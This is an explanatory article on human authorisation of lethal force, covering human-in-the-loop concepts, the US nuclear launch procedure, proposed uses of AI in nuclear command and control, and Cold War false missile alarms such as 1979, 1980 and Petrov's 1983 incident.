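# Human authorisation of lethal force and its extension to AI-assisted decisions

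## Why armed forces require a human decision before weapons are used

Human authorisation means that nobody may use a given weapon until a person with the authority to approve its use has done so. Many armed forces follow some version of this rule. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. At lower levels of command, an officer may have to approve an air strike, or a crew may have to release an air-defence battery before it can fire. One purpose of the rule is to prevent a machine fault or an accident from starting an attack. It has other purposes too, and much of the disagreement about the rule arises because people have different purposes in mind.

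The rule is firmest for nuclear weapons. Seven nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have stated their support for human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes this as a broad but loose consensus. The rule is less consistent for conventional weapons. American officials often reassure audiences that Pentagon policy will always keep a human in the loop, but *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), an article in the magazine Providence, points out that no such policy has ever existed.

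Software has taken over more and more of the work that comes before the decision to use force. A person may still give the order, but based on information that software has assembled.

### From detection to launch

If an early-warning satellite detects a hot spot over the sea, a country that fears missile attack may have a few minutes to work out what it is and what to do.

| Step | What happens | What a person could do here |
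|---|---|---|
| Detection | A satellite picks up heat from a possible rocket engine; later a radar picks up an object | Check that the sensors are working |
| Filtering | Software discards most signals as sunlight, weather, aircraft or debris | Set how much the software discards, and look through the discards |
| Classification | Software labels what remains a ballistic missile and predicts where it will land | Dispute the label, or ask whether another sensor agrees |
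| Recommendation | Staff or software list the responses (wait, fire an interceptor, retaliate) and rank them | Add an option, or ask for more time |
| Authorisation | The person with authority chooses | Approve or refuse |
| Execution | A crew or a machine fires | Refuse, or abort if the weapon allows it |

Most discussion of human control concentrates on authorisation, but the person who authorises works with what the earlier steps pass on. If the filter mistakes a real missile for sunlight on cloud and discards it, that person is never asked to decide. If the classifier labels a space launch as an attack, the person receives the wrong label and needs some reason to doubt it.

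The responses in the table also differ enormously in how much harm a mistake can do. Firing an interceptor by mistake may cost only money, though it can kill people if the supposed missile was an airliner. A mistaken nuclear retaliation starts a nuclear war. A country could therefore consistently let a machine fire the interceptor but require a person to authorise the retaliation, even though both decisions rely on the same track from the same software.

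### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe a person's place in this chain in terms of a loop. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot attack a target until a person approves the attack. The US Defense Department's 2012 wording, quoted by the Arms Control Association, requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human is *on the loop* when the system can attack by itself but a person watches and can stop it. Humans are *out of the loop* when they have no role after the system is activated. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whether or not somebody is watching.

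Autonomous weapons already exist. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini include among them Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. They note that Iron Dome's autonomy has gone unchallenged in international talks because its targets are munitions. They are more worried about the Harpy because the enemy may have moved a radar next to a school by the eighth hour of the flight.

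The need to act quickly pushes armed forces from keeping a human "in the loop" towards keeping one "on the loop". In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles like the one in the example, told a Senate committee that he wanted to make that move. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes his testimony. O'Shaughnessy said the technology would also identify the key decisions that humans must make themselves. That gives the technology a significant role, because it can fail to refer a decision that a human should make.

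Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on where the loop is drawn, which is a well-known weakness of the term. *Principles into Practice* illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and calculates how to hit the target. The pilot is in the loop if it is drawn around the decision to fire, but not if it is drawn around the guidance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Defense Department should drop the term. It remains usable, though, if whoever uses it names the step that the human is in the loop for.

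The question is more pressing for a *decision support system*, software that filters, ranks, summarises or recommends but leaves the order to a person. In the missile example, such software could do all the filtering, classification and recommendation, and the human would still count as in the loop. In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish these systems from automated self-defence, in which a machine starts the fighting. They argue that keeping a human in the loop is not enough when AI supplies most of what that human knows.

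They worry partly about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, when other evidence should prompt doubt. An operator shows this bias by accepting a false missile track despite a blank radar screen, or by overlooking a real missile because no alarm sounded. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) pairs automation bias with algorithm aversion, the opposite habit of distrusting a machine that deserves trust. Using less software would not necessarily make warning systems safer. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that better automation could reduce false alarms and help people get through large amounts of information quickly, but warns that existing automation creates a risk of bias.

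### Always and never

In nuclear planning, *launch on warning* means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before the missiles land. Winnefeld (2019) explains in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that the United States built the ability to respond while under attack so that it could act before a first strike destroyed most of its forces, their command system and even the president. The drawback is that somebody must decide based on sensor data.

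An *automated launch* is one that a machine starts with no human decision at the time. An *unauthorised launch* is carried out by someone who has the means to launch but not the right. An *accidental launch* is either one that nobody with authority intended, for example because of a technical fault, or one that somebody with authority ordered because of a false warning. Requiring human authorisation excludes automated launches by definition. It also guards against faults, provided that locks and procedures enforce it. It doesn't guarantee protection against a false warning, since a person authorises that launch, and it helps only if that person can tell that the warning is false or is cautious enough to wait.

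Weapons must always work when the right person orders their use and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem, now usually called the *always/never dilemma*. Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. Making launch very difficult, for example, could also block an authorised launch. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians keep far tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones.

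Their main example is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior American commanders held this authority. It served "always" because the weapons could still be used after an attack that killed the president or cut communications. But a commander with this authority needs everything required to issue a legitimate order, with no coded lock in the way, and could therefore also issue an illegitimate order that looked genuine to everyone below. Arceneaux argues that states that delegate early in a crisis endanger strategic stability, meaning their ability to get through the crisis without escalating to nuclear weapons.

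A person who checks a warning faces a small version of the same dilemma. They can make two errors, approving a false alarm or refusing a true one. They can avoid either error completely by always refusing or always approving, so a good record on one proves very little. Reducing one error also tends to increase the other. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of screening photographs for skin cancer, where catching more of the real cancers typically means flagging more harmless marks.

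When real attacks are rare, the person checking alarms has to be extremely accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm in a thousand is a real attack and that the person judges 99% of alarms correctly, whether real or false. Over a thousand alarms, that person will very probably approve the real one, but will also approve about ten of the 999 false ones. Ten mistaken retaliations would be intolerable, even though ten false positives for each tumour might be tolerable in medicine, where a doctor can do another test.

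A second, equally accurate check can be added, with a launch allowed only if both approve. If the checks err independently, the expected number of false approvals falls from ten to about 0.1, while the chance of approving a launch when the attack is real falls from 99% to 98%. If both checks rely on the same faulty sensor, they may fail together, and the number of false approvals stays near ten. A second check is therefore far more useful when it rests on *independent evidence*, which is information that would not be wrong for the same reason as the machine output it is checking.

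### What the decision is for

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons for putting a human in a loop, including slowing things down and protecting somebody's job, and complain that policymakers rarely specify which they want. Davidovic (2025) similarly argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that policy proposals for AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on human control, but that nobody has carefully distinguished the various ways to exert it. Five reasons matter most for weapons, and they require different kinds of human involvement.

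One reason to require a human decision is that machines err in different ways from people, so a person may catch a mistake that no person would make. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to image-recognition systems that, under adversarial testing, mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Their argument doesn't depend on humans being more accurate overall. To catch such mistakes, the person needs to see something besides the machine's conclusion, and needs the time, skill and power to stop the attack.

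A civilian case gives a rough idea of how many errors such a person would catch. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud with no human involvement. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is a large improvement but still a very high error rate. The comparison was not an experiment, and the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

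Political control requires much less technical knowledge. Feaver and Geers quote notes from a 1958 meeting at which Eisenhower, discussing who might fire nuclear air-defence weapons, recalled Clausewitz's view that war is a political act. Even if every sensor has classified an attack correctly, a president still has to decide whether to retaliate, and can reasonably decline, perhaps because an ally would suffer or because the war might still stop there. The president has to understand those stakes and have a working line to forces that will obey.

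The law of armed conflict requires a judgment about each attack. *Distinction* means aiming only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. The British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes, expected "the human at the end of the delivery chain" to make the last assessment of proportionality. That person must know who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve, and even an accurate label such as "missile launcher" does not provide this information.

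A human decision about an attack also gives a court someone to hold to account. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that if a machine chose the target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each have a plausible defence. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whose work they discuss, thinks that blaming a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into unsuitable conditions would solve this problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that in a confused battle the commander often can't know whether conditions are suitable. Even when a person makes the decision, holding them to account is fair only if they had what Crootof, Kaminski and Price call "the power, information, judgment, and time" to decide, and were not just a "liability sponge" put there to take the blame.

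The moral objection would remain even if the weapons were perfectly accurate. Human Rights Watch (2012) objected to giving machines the power to decide who lives and dies on the battlefield. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the wrong lies in the missing relationship between killer and killed, because if a machine launches the attack, nobody has decided that this person should die. Burri is unconvinced, arguing that an algorithm shows no disrespect to the people it kills, just as a lion shows none to its prey. Because the objection concerns the lack of human intention behind a death, it hardly applies to an interceptor that destroys only a missile.

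In the missile example, a human decision can meet some of these demands and fail another. If the president retaliates against a false alarm, the order comes from the right office, it is clear who gave it, and no machine decided to kill anyone, but requiring a human decision has completely failed to protect against error.

An officer may approve a strike after a few seconds with a recommendation and nothing to compare it with. The officer's signature gives any later inquiry a named person and may satisfy a formal rule about responsibility, but nobody has checked the target. Crootof, Kaminski and Price suspect that many humans in the loop are "stand-ins" of this kind, present mainly to show that somebody did something about the risk. More diligence from the officer won't necessarily help, because failures in such arrangements often lie outside the human's control, as *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*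 (2025) emphasises.

DiNapoli's strongest objection to the human-in-the-loop requirement is that it sets no minimum standard for the quality of human involvement. Requiring only that a person be present leaves open the difficult question of what that person must know and be able to do for their approval to work as a safeguard.

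## The United States nuclear launch procedure

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, so information has to reach the president and orders have to reach the weapons. The people, sensors, procedures and communications that carry them make up *nuclear command and control*, which American officials call NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, which the armed services added piece by piece from the 1950s.

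A launch order can begin in two ways. In Peter Feaver's phrase, either the military wakes up the president, because sensors indicate an attack, or the president wakes up the military, by asking for a strike when no attack is under way. Planners built the procedure around an incoming attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the procedure from public documents and interviews with former officials who worked inside it.

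### Warning and assessment

American satellites carry infrared sensors that pick up the heat of a large rocket engine soon after it ignites. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to NORAD in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that a missile attack is under way.

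Radars at five large sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, provide confirmation by searching for the missiles in mid-flight and estimating where they will land. The Pentagon calls this double check dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes the official definition as "two independent information sources using different physical principles". The evidence is strictly independent because sunlight that sets off a false alarm in an infrared sensor will not produce a radar echo.

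The radars can identify a long-range missile only about ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure may order a launch before then. The warning system also cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one.

### The conference and the options

General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then bring increasingly senior people into the call, adding the president if necessary. If the sensors showed a massive surprise attack, a senior officer would probably connect the president at once. The call begins as an emergency conference about the threat and becomes a formal nuclear decision conference when the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes.

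The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, can advise if they can be reached, but the president need not ask for advice or follow it. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 memorandum in which General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

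A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds the Black Book of prepared strikes. Planners write these options from the president's guidance, lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict, and STRATCOM revises them as targets appear or vanish. Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too dense for a quick decision, so planners cut it down to a list that one of Bill Clinton's aides compared to a Denny's breakfast menu.

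The president can also wait, or ask for a new plan. STRATCOM could plan a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives. In a short crisis, then, the president would mostly be choosing among plans that others had prepared in advance.

### From the order to the launch

The president proves their identity with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". This code doesn't unlock any weapon. The command centre then converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is authentic and codes that unlock the missiles.

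Crews take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers share control of a squadron of 50. Each crew enters the number of the strike plan, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys together at the set time. This counts as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused. The voting rule addresses both sides of the always/never dilemma because it prevents any one crew from launching alone, without letting the death or refusal of one crew block a launch.

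On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the fire-control key, and a launch reportedly takes four people. If an attack destroyed the underground launch centres, a crew aboard an E-6B aircraft could launch the land-based missiles. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile of either kind after launch.

### The minutes available

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile fired from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Sending the launch order takes about a minute. According to Lewis in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, American crews then need about two minutes to launch land-based missiles and twelve to launch submarine missiles. Knight-Boyle puts the submarine figure at about fifteen. Subtracting these times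 from the incoming missile's flight time gives a rough estimate of the time available to detect the attack and decide whether to launch.

| | US land-based missiles | US submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the order | About 1 minute | About 1 minute |
| Launching after the order arrives | About 2 minutes | 12 to 15 minutes |
| Left for warning, assessment and decision in a 30-minute attack | About 27 minutes | 14 to 17 minutes |
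| Left for the same steps in a 15-minute attack | About 12 minutes | 2 minutes at most |

The president gets only part of the remaining time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts expect this to be less than ten minutes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and persistent critic of the procedure, put it at roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, estimates two to three minutes at best, because it deducts the time staff need to confirm that an attack is real. These are outsiders' estimates, untested in a real attack, but they all imply that the president has less time the longer warning teams spend checking an alarm.

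The deadline applies mainly to the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos. Submarines at sea might well survive an attack on American territory, so their crews don't have to launch before the incoming warheads land. They still need an order, though, and the attack could damage the command system that sends it.

### Two people and a code

The *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to act together at critical steps in handling and launching nuclear weapons. It protects against one person who is disturbed, bribed or mistaken. Engineers can build the rule into the hardware. On the Titan II, a Cold War missile, the launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*, citing the journalist Eric Schlosser).

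The two-person rule works only if neither person knows a way around it. "Sigma 14" access covers information on how to defeat a weapon's protections, and a Department of Defense directive bars anyone who has it from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. The rule does not stop two people who conspire or who sincerely believe the same mistaken order.

A *permissive action link* is a lock in a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s, when it kept many weapons in Europe alongside allied forces, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the weapons assigned to NATO. The first were little more than mechanical locks, and later versions use encryption. Submarine crews kept some physical ability to launch without outside permission until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device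 to its Trident missiles.

A permissive action link is a lock meant to stop a thief, an allied unit or a rogue crew from using a weapon they already hold. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that such measures "prevent or delay unauthorized use", so a thief with enough time and skill might still defeat it. The lock also does not stop a warhead from exploding in a fire. Designers addressed that danger separately by using less sensitive explosives, as Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, explains in the podcast ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Because the unlocking codes are sent with the launch order, the lock does not block any order that the president properly gives.

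### Genuine orders and wise orders

Almost everyone below the president checks only whether an order is genuine. The command centre checks the president's code, and the crews check the codes in the message. A launch officer underground doesn't know why the order came or whether the United States has been attacked, so has no basis for judging whether the order is lawful. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the proper chain of command. The punishment for disobeying a lawful order in wartime can be death.

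The STRATCOM commander and the senior officers at the command centre are better placed, because they can see the warning data, and they have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Kehler said that if a president called unprompted to ask for a strike, he would look for an "entering argument", meaning a reason to be discussing nuclear weapons at all. If he found none, he would ask for more information before considering refusal. The Congressional Research Service similarly expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. There is time to consult when no missiles are on the way.

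A false warning of nuclear attack removes the protection that officers might otherwise provide by objecting to a launch order, because they see the same data as the president and retaliation appears lawful. The president's card is real, the codes match and the crews turn their keys. Locks and two-person teams therefore guard well against an unauthorised launch but do little to stop a valid order based on a false alarm. Several such alarms occurred during the Cold War. The president decides whether to launch, with whatever advice arrives in a few minutes.

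### The dispute over sole authority

Harry Truman took personal control of the atomic bomb in August 1945, and in 1948 the National Security Council formally left the decision to use it to the president. Knight-Boyle thinks Truman wanted control partly to keep the weapon from a trigger-happy general. His successors delegated some of this control. Until 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance required commanders to attack both the Soviet Union and China with full nuclear force if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson revised those orders at the unanimous urging of his advisers. The last formal delegation to a commander appears to have ended in 1992.

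Defenders of sole authority point out that anyone whose consent the president needs could also block retaliation. If the law required the defence secretary to agree, an enemy could disable the arsenal by killing the secretary, and an honest disagreement between the secretary and the president could also prevent a launch. A presidential appointee might not be much of a check anyway. But Blair argued that a deranged president could start a nuclear war "that no one could forestall, veto, or stop".

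Officials have occasionally tried to improvise a veto. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to seek his approval or Henry Kissinger's if Nixon ordered a launch. The officers were not obliged to comply. Relying on soldiers to disobey the president is also a poor safeguard in a democracy.

Both sides mostly agree that a president has no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack on the United States, so reformers concentrate on first use. A 2025 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would instead have the defence secretary certify that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Knight-Boyle objects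 that officials could argue about whether those conditions applied while time ran out. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, worries less about a president who launches on a whim than about one who behaves erratically during a war, when a first strike is easier to justify legally.

These proposals would do little about false warnings. Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that earlier reforms tried to stop rogue officers and mistakes in the field, while current ones try to prevent an unwise first strike. A launch on a false warning would be a first strike, but everyone involved would believe it was retaliation, so an exemption for enemy attack would allow it.

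### The dispute over launch on warning

The United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the analyst Tom Collina want to give up that option and take the missiles off alert. They argue that retaliation doesn't have to be immediate to deter an attack. They also argue that a president is under pressure to use the missiles before losing them because the silos are vulnerable, and that the United States would start a nuclear war if it launched on a false alarm.

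Supporters reply that launch on warning is only an option, that a president can always wait, and that having the option strengthens deterrence because an enemy can't count on destroying the missiles in the ground. According to the Congressional Research Service, some supporters also think a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack. Weaver adds that on an ordinary day only some submarines are at sea and no bombers are on alert, so losing the silos would badly reduce what a president could do later.

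Weaver's argument is strongest for a surprise attack on an ordinary day. But a real attack is least likely then, so an alarm is most likely to be false and the president has the best reason to wait. In a crisis a real attack is more believable, but by then the United States could have sent more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, which would make the silos less important. (Knight-Boyle warns that an adversary might see those preparations as a threat.) It is therefore hard to describe a situation in which launching on warning would be wise. The option may still deter, because an enemy can't be certain that a president would decide against using it.

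Taking the missiles off alert raises separate problems. Weaver says the Minuteman's guidance system runs continuously and fairly often fails to restart after maintenance. He also expects that if Russia and the United States both took their missiles off alert, they would race to restore them in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. Neither objection applies to a president who keeps the missiles on alert but decides not to launch on sensor data alone.

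Feaver proposes missile defences that could shoot down the first wave of an attack, giving the president more time. Russia and China could respond by building more missiles, and both have already cited American defences as a reason for developing new weapons.

### AI in warning, planning and communications

American officials say they want AI to speed up nuclear decisions, but that a human will make them. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority (quoted in Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the validation of orders or the principle that humans must act to carry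 out a president's decision.

Admiral Richard Correll took over STRATCOM in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that, at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's modernisation tasks, alongside new command and control. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he has also called for machine learning and AI to provide "decision and warfighting advantage". He does not name a particular system in these statements or specify which step of the launch sequence it would serve.

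Early warning is the only area where AI is reportedly already in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes "simpler forms of AI" in early-warning sensors and predicts that decision-support tools will follow. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The two accounts conflict, perhaps because they use different definitions of AI. Software that sorts sensor signals is very different from a language model that advises a president. Even so, Shanahan's claim is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony unless "directly" has a very narrow meaning.

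The public record on planning consists mostly of ideas. Vaddi, speaking for himself, suggests that AI could combine intelligence faster than staff can and recommend options, for example by flagging a target that an earlier strike has probably destroyed. Chris McGuire, another former official on the same podcast, thinks AI belongs throughout nuclear command and control, provided that the president decides whether to start using nuclear weapons. On communications, Cotton spoke in 2024 of sharing data with allies faster. Cortino and Murphy are more concerned that an adversary's AI could disrupt orders or sensor data.

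AI in these roles would change the information the president uses to decide whether to order a launch, but not the codes and keys. Faster analysis could reduce the time it takes to check an alarm, but using AI could also make the check less reliable. If one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw in it could make both sensors appear to confirm an attack that was not happening.

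Shanahan is particularly worried about AI used outside the nuclear system, in intelligence analysis and conventional surveillance, because its output can reach nuclear decision-makers without being labelled as AI-generated. He recommends that the United States require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

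## False missile warnings from 1960 to 1995

American, Soviet and Russian warning systems have all reported missile attacks that were not happening. Advocates of keeping a human in nuclear decisions often cite five of these false alarms, because each time people received a warning and nobody launched.

| Alarm | What the machine reported | Cause | Time available | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
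| October 1960 | Dozens of Soviet missiles | A radar in Greenland picked up the moon | About 15 minutes | NORAD headquarters |
| November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine missiles | Test data got into the live system | 3 to 7 minutes for the president to decide | Senior officers, possibly the national security adviser |
| June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | A chip turned zeros into twos | Up to 30 minutes, less for submarine missiles | Senior officers, possibly the national security adviser |
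| September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight on clouds | About 20 minutes | Disputed |
| January 1995 | One missile, off Norway | A research rocket | Perhaps 10 to 15 minutes | The Russian president |

### Moonrise over Greenland

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a set of large American radars that faced the Soviet Union across the Arctic and could give about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack. On 5 October 1960 its new station in Greenland reported dozens of incoming missiles. The computer rated the warning 99.9% certain, according to RTVI's summary of an article on AI and deterrence by the political scientist Nathan Orlando.

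The radar had picked up the rising moon. The radar's pulses took about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return. No missile within range could return an echo that late, but the computer had no rule for discarding late echoes and treated them as reflections from something much nearer. The programmers hadn't thought of the moon, and a figure like 99.9% covers only the explanations they thought of.

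NORAD could not check the warning against a second type of sensor, because the United States did not yet have working warning satellites. In the usual account, the command's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a claim that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. If so, the alert was brief. Orlando writes that the station corrected its report before NORAD had told the president.

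### Test data at NORAD

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing its main computer with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

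A simulated attack makes a particularly bad false alarm because it is designed to look real. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, sent President Carter an explanation, which survives with a covering note by Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the display as false. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw contradictions within a minute because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officers dismissed the alarm in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft still took off, though the president was not on board.

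Brown also told Carter that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews were at their highest alert and bomber crews were boarding their planes. According to a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is nearly the opposite of Brown's version. People in the White House noticed that Brown was defending his own department's system. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, called the account "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and wanted an explicit statement of what had happened. His note is in the State Department's *National Security Policy*.

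The best-known detail of the November 1979 alarm may actually date from June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a 3 a.m. call that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. In a second call the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), another version of the same article, dates it to June 1980. Carter heard about the November alarm only afterwards, and wrote on Brown's memorandum that it "should have been reported to me immediately".

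### A 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip failed in the equipment that prepared the messages, and some of the zeros became twos.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, reconstructs the false alert of 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of any launch. Their own screens received data by a different route, and they could not see what NORAD was sending out. SAC's bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

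*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's report to Carter, adds that twelve minutes after SAC's first warning, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. It then showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed, which was easy to check.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded that the warning was false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, partly to close the incident formally. Under the conference procedures, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to fly, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position in Washington but stayed on the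 ground, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on to the Pentagon.

Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They found it when the error recurred, but a program change meant to catch a repeat missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater were emphatic that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. No one had ever convened a missile attack conference, which is the level of conference that includes the president. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, concluded that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 a GAO witness testified that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

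The senators and the auditors were partly talking about different dangers. Starting a bomber's engines falls far short of launching a missile, and SAC did it because it could be undone. But Soviet officers might have seen the bombers being prepared and reacted. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had written to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 about a chain reaction between the two warning systems, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

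### Stanislav Petrov

In 1983, senior Soviet officials feared that NATO might use an exercise as cover for an attack. The country's leader, Yuri Andropov, had previously chaired the KGB, and in a speech from that time, published by the National Security Archive (2018), he made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. New American missiles due in Europe would be able to hit hardened targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

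On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported five American Minuteman missiles. It had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. In the popular version of what happened next, which Orlando gives, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to report the warning to his superiors, who would almost certainly have launched. In this account, he prevented a war by doing nothing, because he reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles.

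Several parts of this account are doubtful. Petrov told interviewers that he did telephone his superiors to tell them the alarm was false. He also said he was never sure, and put the odds at about even. Besides the small number of missiles, he cited his distrust of a new system and the lack of confirmation from ground radars. The lack of radar confirmation was a weak reason in the first minutes, because ground radars cannot detect a missile still below the horizon. Nearly everything known about his reasoning comes from his own recollections years later.

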